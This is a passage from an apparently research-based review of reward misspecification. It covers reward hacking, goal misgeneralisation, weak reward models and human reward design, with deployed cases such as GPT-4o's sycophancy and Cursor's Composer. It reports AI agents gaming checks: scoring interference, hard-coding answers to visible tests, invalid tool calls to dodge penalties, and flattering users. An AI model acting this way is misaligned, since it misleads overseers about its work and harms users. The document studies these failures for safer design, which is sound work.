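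An agent may earn a high reward without doing the task (reward hacking). Its behaviour may take it into conditions that the designer's tests did not cover. It may also learn a goal that matched the reward in training and keep pursuing that goal where the two differ (goal misgeneralisation). The task metric can fall in all three cases, but the reward helps distinguish hacking from misgeneralisation, because it stays high when an agent hacks it and drops when an agent pursues the wrong goal in new conditions.

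### Flawed rewards and stronger agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made an early systematic study of reward hacking. They used four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the video game Riverraid. For each, they wrote a "true reward" as the task metric and trained agents on flawed substitutes, or proxies. Some of the nine proxies gave the right terms the wrong weights, others measured the wrong quantity, and one measured traffic speed on only part of the road.

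They then varied the size of the agents' neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but with five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size, and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively.

The clearest example is a car joining a busy highway from a side road. The true reward was higher for shorter journeys, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Suppose 19 cars on the highway travel at 30 metres per second, or at 27 while they let another car in. If the car joins, the average speed of all 20 is 27. If it stays stopped on the side road, the average is (19 × 30 + 0)/20 = 28.5, so the proxy reward is higher even though the car never arrives. Small networks learned to join the highway and slow the traffic slightly, while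 large ones learned to stop.

Capabilities other than network size also affected the true reward. Finer control of the car's acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, with a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

Some of the harm depends on whose aims the true reward represents. In the insulin simulation, the proxy reward was for protecting the patient from dangerously low blood sugar. Larger networks did this better, but they used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall, even after subtracting the savings from prevented hospital visits. Pan and colleagues took the point of view of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but a patient who could afford the insulin might prefer the larger network.

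These results are a problem for any designer who chooses a reward by testing it on a weak agent. Suppose reward A has a loophole, while reward B has none but is harder to learn from. Across ten kinds of floor, weak agents score about 80 with A and 75 with B, with the same variance. Strong agents score 20 with A, because they find the loophole, and 90 with B. A designer who ran a crossed array with weak agents would choose A. No analysis of the weak agents' scores would reveal the loophole, because it doesn't affect the mean or the variance until an agent can exploit it.

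The designer could add capability to the array as another factor, but only at levels that exist today. Extrapolating from those levels is risky if performance falls as abruptly as it did in four of the nine cases.

### Reward hacking in language models

Recent experiments give language models realistic work and check separately whether they did it. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on jobs such as cleaning data, searching system logs and speeding up programs. Each model could run commands and edit files. A program outside the model's workspace recomputed the correct answer, and a set of rules applied to the record of the model's actions flagged shortcuts such as skipping required steps or interfering with the scoring. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones, and disagreed with the rules on three of the 100.

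The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% to 13.9%. The table shows four of the models on standard tasks and on harder versions, which required more work but offered the same shortcuts.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and their initial training on text. V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero's relied on reinforcement learning. The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, but other differences in the later training could also be responsible. General ability alone does not explain the differences, since Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of the standard tasks, 88.5% and 87.9%.

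The smallest rates Thaman reports, 0.4% to 0.8% for V3, are hard to reconcile with the stated sample sizes. Those imply roughly 70 results per model for each kind of task, so a single exploit would give a rate above 1%. The gap between V3 and R1-Zero is far too large for this to matter, but small differences between models may not be meaningful.

Exploits were also more common when the models had to complete several steps in a row. The rate rose slowly up to four steps and then jumped at five, the first step whose result the model could not check itself. A designer who tested only chains of two and four steps would have had no warning of the jump, and using a small array means assuming that such jumps don't occur.

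*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on text games and also found that hacking increased with difficulty for most models and games. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. *EvilGenie* (2025) found far more hacking on ambiguous programming problems than on unambiguous ones, though only 9 of its 154 problems were ambiguous.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far a visible score can overstate a program's quality. They asked coding agents to write 30 programs, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that each checked one feature, while hidden tests checked the same features in combination, as a user would need them. A correct program passes both sets, so the difference between the two pass rates measures the overstatement.

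The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. On programs whose reference version had under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between visible and hidden test pass rates was 21 percentage points. On those with over 25,000 lines, the largest gap was 100 points, where an agent passed every visible test and no hidden one. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length, although individual programs varied widely around this trend.

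A large gap does not prove that an agent cheated. One agent wrote a 2,900-line program that only stored the answers to the visible tests, but others built features that worked separately and failed together, as a careless programmer might. In both cases, a designer who used the visible tests as the response would have chosen settings based on an unreliable measure.

Stronger models had smaller gaps in Zhao and colleagues' tests, which seems to contradict the traffic experiment. A likely explanation is that a program written without cheating can pass every visible test, so a stronger agent can earn the full score by doing the work. In the traffic simulation, joining the highway earned less than stopping, so a stronger agent had more to gain from the exploit. Whether greater capability is harmful may therefore depend on the reward. The overall trend is also unclear, since *EvilGenie* found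 no significant change in hacking over time across all its models but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models.

Improving the reward and enlarging the model can both reduce reward hacking. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, the lowest rate of hacking was still 11.9%, which came from the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, trained on clean data with the better of two rewards.

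### Reward models as gauges

Developers often cannot compute whether an answer is good, so they train a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its score as the reward. This score can itself be sensitive to noise, and several studies have measured how sensitive it is.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on questions with a better and a worse answer, before and after altering them in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing, adding typing errors or changing the layout. On chat questions, one reward model picked the better answer 93.6% of the time before the changes and 78.3% after. On reasoning questions, its accuracy fell from 86.6% to 65.9%. Some reward models did worse than chance after certain changes.

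They then trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. It scored 82.6% on the altered chat questions, better than the standard model, but only 90.5% on the originals, so a designer who looked only at the originals would have rejected the more robust model. The extra training also helped with changes other than paraphrasing, and language models trained with this reward model won up to 59% of comparisons against those trained with the standard one.

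Deliberately flawed answers are even harder for reward models to score correctly. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs made up of a good answer and one that exploits a weakness in scoring. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs. On one kind of exploit, one model did so in only 21% of pairs, so training on its scores would have encouraged that exploit. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

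*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated over 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them written by people and not previously published. Scores were about 20 points lower than on an older test. Some of this drop comes from the format, because most of the new test requires choosing the best of four answers, while the old one used two. A reward model that ranks the right answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time, with independent errors, would choose it from four answers only 0.9³ = 73% of the time, so the format alone could account for most of the drop.

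Their training experiments matter more to someone choosing a reward. A reward model with a high test score could still produce a poor language model if the two came from different model families. A designer therefore cannot choose a reward model separately from the model it will train.

### Noise that depends on the policy

An agent that moves around can break the assumption about noise by choosing where to go.

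Imagine a robot that delivers parcels in an office building. The designer can give speed a low or a high weight in the reward (w = −1 or +1). Each trained agent runs on a test track whose grip varies as much as the grip of the building's corridors. Let z be the grip, in units that give the corridors a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In this invented case, the delivery score is

y = 70 + 5w + 4z

There is no control-by-noise interaction, so both weights give the same variance, 4² = 16. The designer chooses the high weight because it has the better mean, 75 against 65.

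But the building also has a shortcut across a loading bay, where rain blows in. Grip there has a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 3. The low-weight agent keeps to the corridors, while the high-weight agent always takes the shortcut, so its mean score becomes 75 + 4 × (−3) = 63 and its variance becomes 4² × 3² = 144.

| Weight on speed | Mean on the track | Variance on the track | Mean in use | Variance in use |
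|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 65 | 16 | 65 | 16 |
| High | 75 | 16 | 63 | 144 |

The high weight now has the worse mean and nine times the variance. The equation is correct in both places, but the outer array covered the wrong floors for one of the two agents.

The designer could instead test complete deliveries and vary the weather, which the robot cannot influence. The grip under its wheels would then be part of the response. Such a test is harder to arrange for a language model in conversation, because what a user writes next depends on what the model just wrote.

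The same problem affects reward models, whose errors matter most on the kinds of answers the policy learns to give. Suppose a reward model overrates one unusual kind of answer by 10 points and scores everything else correctly. If that kind makes up 1% of the reward model's training data, the average error on those data is 0.1 points. But the policy gets more reward by giving such answers, and if it comes to give them half the time, the average error on its answers is 5 points. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound of this form, which multiplies the reward model's error on its training data by a factor that measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those data.

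An agent's past behaviour can also be one of the conditions that affect what it does. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, models that kept a memory between games tended to hack again once they had started. Tests that begin each game with an empty memory would miss this.

### Goals that match the reward only in training

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

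They also let some agents pass through the wall at the end of the level. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The agents had apparently learned to go right, not to reach the coin or even the wall.

A simple success rate can hide this failure, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and its trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels with random coin positions, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin.

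Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and a larger share helped more. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20% of the level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, agents kept relying on the cheese's location until the researchers varied its position over quite a large area.

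An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal is not perfectly correlated with the reward. In another maze, agents earned a reward for opening chests and used up one key for each. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

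No choice of reward can rule out this kind of failure by itself. Suppose one designer wants the agent to get the coin, another wants it to reach the end of the level, and each rewards what they want. If the coin is always at the end, the two rewards are identical throughout training, so the same algorithm, settings and random seed produce the same agent. Once the coin is moved, that agent cannot be right for both designers. For any reward, there is another that agrees with it throughout training and differs elsewhere, so something other than the reward must determine which one the agent's behavior fits outside training.

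The training algorithm and the form of the network both influence which goal an agent learns, but their effects are hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in similar mazes.

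Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, most of which included something new to it. The agents' choices were consistent enough that giving each object a single score for each agent predicted, in about 90% of cases, which object of a pair the agent would choose more often. Most of the agents had trained on one object and then on another, and they still favoured features of the first, even when those features played no part in the second stage. An agent's goals in new conditions may therefore depend on earlier training that the current designer did not choose, a particular concern for anyone who starts from an existing language model.

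Varied training remains the best-supported remedy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a little variety may not be enough. Suppose the best possible return is 1 in every maze, and the cheese is away from its usual corner in 1% of them. An agent that always goes to the corner averages 0.99. If training stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may produce this agent.

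They propose training that aims to reduce the agent's largest regret, which is how far its return falls below the best possible in the same maze. The agent that goes to the corner has a regret of 1 whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the training program can look for such mazes and use them more often. They prove that an agent within a small margin of the best by this standard falls short by no more than that margin in any mixture of the same mazes.

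Ordinary domain randomisation worked only when mazes that distinguish the intended goal from other goals made up about 10% of training in two of the three kinds of maze tested, and 1% in the third. The strongest regret-based method, which was given the best possible return in each maze, worked even when the share was 0.001%. Designers rarely know that value, and when the method used estimated returns, it did worse than ordinary randomisation in the maze with keys and chests. The method also requires a way to produce these unusual mazes and a reward that is correct in them.

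### Testing the agent that people will use

A designer can catch many of these failures by measuring the task metric separately from the reward throughout training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) does this for a language model trained with another model as judge. The reward is the judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct, and each answer is also checked against a key that the judge isn't given. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers. The judge therefore stayed about as accurate while the trained model's answers changed, though the run was short and the model was small (1.7 billion parameters).

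The measurement also has to be out of the agent's reach. Thaman restricted access to files, protected the scoring and checked each step. These changes cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Thaman expects such measures to help less as models become better at finding subtle exploits.

The tests should include conditions in which the task is hard to do honestly or in which two plausible goals lead to different behaviour. Two of Thaman's models had no recorded exploits on the standard tasks but a few on the hard ones. Each increase is too small to be reliable on its own, but none of the 13 models had a lower exploit rate on the hard tasks. Similarly, a few CoinRun levels with the coin in the middle would have revealed the agents' real goal, which no number of levels with the coin at the end could have shown.

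If the designer adjusts the reward until the agent passes these tests, they are optimising for the tests too. They therefore have to hold some conditions back until the end and use them for the confirmation run.

That final test has to use the agent that will go into service, because results from an earlier or weaker version may not hold. Pan and colleagues compared the proxy with the true reward in agents early in training and in fully trained ones. The two rewards were positively correlated in most cases, even where hacking occurred, but the correlation was weaker after training. A designer who checked the proxy only early in training would have overrated it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, giving the coding agents more attempts did not remove the gap between their results on visible and hidden tests, and the worst gaps often grew.

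Comparing a new agent's actions with those of a trusted one is a weaker substitute. Pan and colleagues tested three automatic detectors that do this. Each did well on some tasks but scored below 60% on at least one, where guessing would score 50%.

### Limiting optimisation of the reward

Designers can also restrain training to limit how much the agent exploits errors in the reward. For language models, they often subtract from the reward a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's choice of answers has moved from the starting model's. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment that used a fixed reward model in place of human judges. As training on an imperfect proxy increased the divergence K, the score from the fixed model first rose in proportion to √K and then declined.

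Suppose the true score is √K − 0.1K. It rises to a peak of 2.5 at K = 25 and falls back to zero at K = 100. A designer who stopped at the peak would get most of the benefit of a flawed reward without the later harm.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a small case exactly. Training maximises

(average proxy reward) − K/λ

so a larger λ means a weaker restraint. The proxy overrates some poor answers that the starting model rarely gives. The true reward begins at 0.31, rises to about 0.67 as λ increases, and falls to 0.40 at λ = 20. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) likewise finds that a proxy that misjudges the best answers can look acceptable at small divergences, but that the model's win rate collapses at larger ones. A proxy that ranks the best answers correctly can guide training well even if it makes mistakes about poor ones.

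*GRPO-Guard* (2025), a paper on image-generation models, notes that a heavy KL penalty can slow real improvement as well as hacking, and that stopping early may leave a model undertrained. The right strength of restraint depends on the proxy's errors, so a designer has to treat it as another control factor and use the task metric to choose it.

A limit also offers little protection when the proxy overrates something the starting model already does often. In a second case from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, the proxy's largest error was on a common answer. A method that could adjust only one number, within a fixed limit, raised the proxy reward to 0.87 but lowered the true reward from 0.31 to 0.04.

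## Evidence from reward designers and deployed systems

In most of the experiments so far, researchers fixed the candidate rewards in advance or had a program search for them. Outside these experiments, people usually write a reward by hand, watch what an agent does with it, and revise it. Whether the final reward works under other conditions depends partly on which conditions they happened to try.

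### Thirty designers and twelve layouts

Booth and colleagues watched 30 people design a reward for Hungry Thirsty, the grid world with food in one corner and water in another. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, and 17 were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings.

The food can be in any of the four corners and the water in any of the other three, which makes 12 layouts. On the smaller of the study's two grids, food and water are between 3 and 9 steps apart. The program picked a layout at random whenever a participant trained a new agent, and participants had to find a reward that would work in all 12.

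Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward by calculating the best policy for it in a given layout, then comparing that policy's time without hunger with the best possible. This tests whether a reward transfers to a new layout when the agent is retrained there, and it excludes failures to learn. Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) passed in the easiest layouts, with food and water in adjacent corners, and 14 (47%) passed in the hardest, with food and water in opposite corners. At least 11 people therefore submitted a reward that described the task correctly in the easy layouts but not in the hard ones.

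One of these rewards gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of them, and 1 for being neither. An agent can collect 0.5 on most steps by staying at the water and drinking. To earn more, it should reach the food before it becomes thirsty again, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The chance of arriving in time is 0.9³ = 73% if the food is 3 steps away and 0.9⁹ = 39% if it is 9 steps away. In the distant layouts, the best policy for this reward was to stay at the water. During the session, the same participant had said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could lead an agent to do this.

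Trying every reward in all 12 layouts would have been an outer array, with the layout as the noise factor. Random layouts are a poor substitute when there are so few runs. Participants tried about four different rewards on average. Food and water are in opposite corners in 4 of the 12 layouts, so a reward that someone tried once had a two-in-three chance of not being tested in any of those layouts. Comparisons between rewards were also unfair, because a good reward in a hard layout could look worse than a poor one in an easy layout.

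Testing each of four rewards on all 12 layouts takes 48 runs, which won't fit in an hour when a full run with a neural network takes 3 to 11 minutes. Testing them on one easy and one hard layout would take eight runs and could expose most of the rewards that fail when the food is far away. But the program selected the layouts, so we can't tell from the study how many participants would have tested the hard ones if they could.

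Booth and colleagues also looked for rewards that participants had overfitted to an algorithm. They used three standard algorithms to train new agents on every reward tried by the 22 people who had tried several and whose final choice worked in the easy layouts. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a rejected reward beat the final one by a set margin with at least one algorithm. DDQN agents averaged about 28 steps without hunger per episode with a reward that one participant rejected, and 0.2 with the reward that the same participant submitted.

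The 68% figure may be too high. The margin was only 4 steps per episode, averaged over ten runs, and a gap of that size can arise by chance when several rejected rewards are compared across three algorithms. A second measure, which averaged each reward's results over the three algorithms, found overfitting in 11 of 24 people (46%). Neither measure used the participants' own algorithm settings, so neither shows that the final reward was the best one under those settings.

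The participants' comments suggest why so many rewards failed. Most participants (83%) judged each state separately, reasoning that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and being both is worst. An agent maximises the total reward over many steps, but only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. In ranking the states, one participant assigned 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy for that reward was to drink forever.

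### How practitioners choose rewards

Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners at two large companies and two universities, all of whom had designed a reward in the past year. Twenty-two (92%) had refined their latest reward by trial and error. To judge a reward, 18 watched the trained agent and 15 plotted a performance metric. Six plotted the return from the reward they were changing, although returns under different rewards are not comparable. Fifteen had started from someone else's reward, perhaps written for different conditions. Booth and colleagues did not ask whether the practitioners had varied the conditions in their tests.

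Trial and error can leave a reward with unwanted effects. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 research papers on self-driving cars. The researchers behind eight of the papers described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. Thirteen of the 19 rewards included shaping, such as a penalty for changing lanes. That penalty may encourage steady driving on a clear road, but it also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

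Knox and colleagues found nine papers with enough detail to compare the total reward for a drive that crashes halfway with the total for staying parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total. The other two scored parking above a certain crash, but still scored driving above parking when crashes were very frequent.

The tolerance is easy to calculate. Suppose a successful one-kilometre trip earns 10, a trip that ends in a crash halfway earns −90, and staying parked earns 0. If p is the share of trips that succeed, driving and parking are equally good when

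10p − 90(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 0.9. Nine successful trips and half of a failed one make 9.5 km, so this reward favours driving whenever the car averages more than 9.5 km per crash. Even the most cautious of the nine real rewards would favour a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 in the United States.

The calculation leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. A defender could also argue that a heavy crash penalty teaches an agent early in training to stay parked. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start with a light penalty and raise it to its proper value as the agent improves. Designers may never notice the problem if they don't compare their agents with a parked car.

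These rewards came from research projects, so they are weak evidence about the cars that companies run today. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still criticised driving rewards for lumping objectives together and ignoring the driving context. Knox and colleagues had suggested handling differences such as regional driving customs by either writing a reward for each context or giving the agent the context as an input. A designer using robust parameter design would instead look for one compromise reward to use across contexts.

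More recent studies have tested ways to help designers. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for LunarLander without training any agents. Each practitioner saw 15 pairs of video clips and which landing an expert preferred in each pair. All 11 could check the reward their weights gave each clip. Six also saw a score, based on Kendall's τ, for how well their weights agreed with the expert overall.

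Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the score and 20% of the time otherwise. Muslimani and colleagues report a standard error of 20 percentage points for the five people without the score, which is possible only if one reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. One more working reward in that group would have doubled its average, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* also reports a benefit when 11 practitioners used the score to choose between finished rewards for Hungry Thirsty.

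Scoring a reward on clips takes almost no computing, so a designer could include clips from many conditions, such as landings in strong wind. This would reveal a reward that is higher for the worse landing in wind, but not one that an agent struggles to learn from. The practitioners also found the work laborious, changing their weights an average of 44 times with the score and 50 without it.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

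In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) assume that designers will always leave something out. Their agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants and interprets it based on the conditions the designer considered.

Let w be the true reward weights, v the weights that the designer wrote down and D the environment the designer had in mind. They assume that

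P(v | w, D) ∝ exp(β × average reward under w of the behaviour that v produces in D)

A designer is therefore more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour in D. β is larger for a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w, given the v the designer wrote.

Their example is a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt to grass. The designer's maps have no lava, so the designer never considers it. On those maps, every weight on lava produces the same behaviour, so the written reward is no evidence for one weight over another.

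Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, and a new map has a six-step route across one square of lava and a ten-step detour around it. The reward for crossing the lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10.

| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −16 | −6 | 4 | −6 | −16 |
| Detour | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

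An agent that maximises the average crosses the lava, even though it represents its uncertainty correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their agent plan for the worst case, so it takes the detour.

They tested this on maps where lava covered 5% of the squares. Their agent entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when their agent had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Both agents did worse when a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because the program could mistake lava for the target.

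Planning for the worst case also makes the agent avoid good things that the designer hadn't thought of, such as a pot of gold. The method assumes that designers make random errors. The results of Booth and colleagues partly support this assumption, since more rewards were valid in the easy layouts than in the hard ones. But many of the errors came from the same habit, judging each state separately, and five of the 30 rewards failed even in the easiest layouts.

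The agent needs a record of the designer's test conditions, which the designer would have after using an outer array. The agent also replans for each new map, so the method can't directly protect a frozen policy.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring an earlier version on April 28.

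The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

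Two changes can together cause a problem that neither causes alone. Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points less than a frank one on the main reward but 1 point more on user ratings. If the main reward has weight m and the ratings have weight r, the model gains r − 2m by flattering.

| Version | m | r | Gain from flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Ratings added | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
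| Main reward weakened | 0.6 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Both changes | 0.6 | 1.5 | +0.3 |

Flattery yields a net gain only after both changes. Their effects on the gain are additive, but the best behaviour switches when the gain passes zero, so a designer who tested each change separately would see no sign of the switch. OpenAI tests many small adjustments independently before combining them.

OpenAI also tested the combined model. It did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the user trial. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable* adds that users returned to this version more often and that the team responsible for the model's tone warned against releasing it.

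OpenAI judges user trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to improve. The trial's measurement therefore wasn't independent of the setting under test, which breaks the method's first assumption. Adding more users would not have fixed this.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, let behaviour problems block a release and give more weight to hands-on testing. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes OpenAI figures that show later progress. On a fixed test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, a drop of 64%. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones, so the fixed test gave a fair idea of the improvement in use. But *GPT-5s Are Alive* warns that targeting sycophancy may make it subtler rather than remove it.

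The GPT-4o case shows that a change of reward can pass both fixed tests and a user trial and still fail in general use. We can't tell from it how often this happens, or how much of the harm came from the ratings. Comparing all eight combinations of the three changes, each present or absent, could have separated their effects, but OpenAI's account doesn't include this comparison.

### A reward that spread and a reward with gaps

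A reward intended for one condition can also change behaviour in others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. The reward that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality happened to favour metaphors about these creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

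OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy. But during training, mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without those instructions. Some of the model's answers also became training examples for later models. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

Knox and colleagues suggest a separate reward for each context. This is harder to do if one network serves every context, because the designer then needs to test each reward's effect in all of them, including those where it was never meant to apply.

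Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, tries to reduce the mismatch between training and use by training on its customers' real work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes turning users' responses into rewards and releasing a new version of the Composer coding model as often as every five hours. In a trial with users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These are averages over all users, so they do not show whether the gains held for each type of user or project.

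Cursor trained Composer on real work, but the reward still had flaws. Composer makes a "tool call" when it runs a command or reads a file. Cursor at first discarded any attempt with an invalid call. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, a task with a 30% chance of success earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a discarded attempt incurs no penalty. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Byrne and Taguchi would have had a similar problem if they had left out every test in which a weak connector came off before they could read the gauge.

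Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the decline in edits through its monitoring and then changed the reward. It fixed the first flaw by counting broken calls as failures.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because users want their work done. That is plausible for programming, where bad code soon causes trouble. It is less convincing for conversation, since the users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o liked it.

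### Which cases become public

These reports are a biased sample. Companies have a strong reason to explain failures that users can see, but little reason to document an objective that worked as intended. OpenAI published its longer account of the GPT-4o update after public criticism, including from Willison (2025), a blogger who had called its first account "relatively thin". Goblins are also easy to notice and count, while a slight rise in unjustified confidence might go unnoticed and therefore unreported.

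Suppose companies release 100 updates, of which 90 work and 10 fail. Users notice five of the failures, and the companies publish accounts of those five and of two successes. A reader would see five failures in seven cases, or 71%, when the true rate is 10%. The reader can't correct for this without knowing how many successes and failures went unreported. Reports on robots have the same bias, since a maker has little reason to write about a robot that works without problems at fifty sites.

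Comparing predictions with results for every release would give a fairer picture. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* estimates how often the model will break the company's content rules in use. It warns that traffic changes over time and that real contexts are hard to reproduce in a test, but OpenAI says that in its earlier research such estimates could predict whether a violation rate would rise sharply. Such predictions cover only the problems a company has thought to measure.
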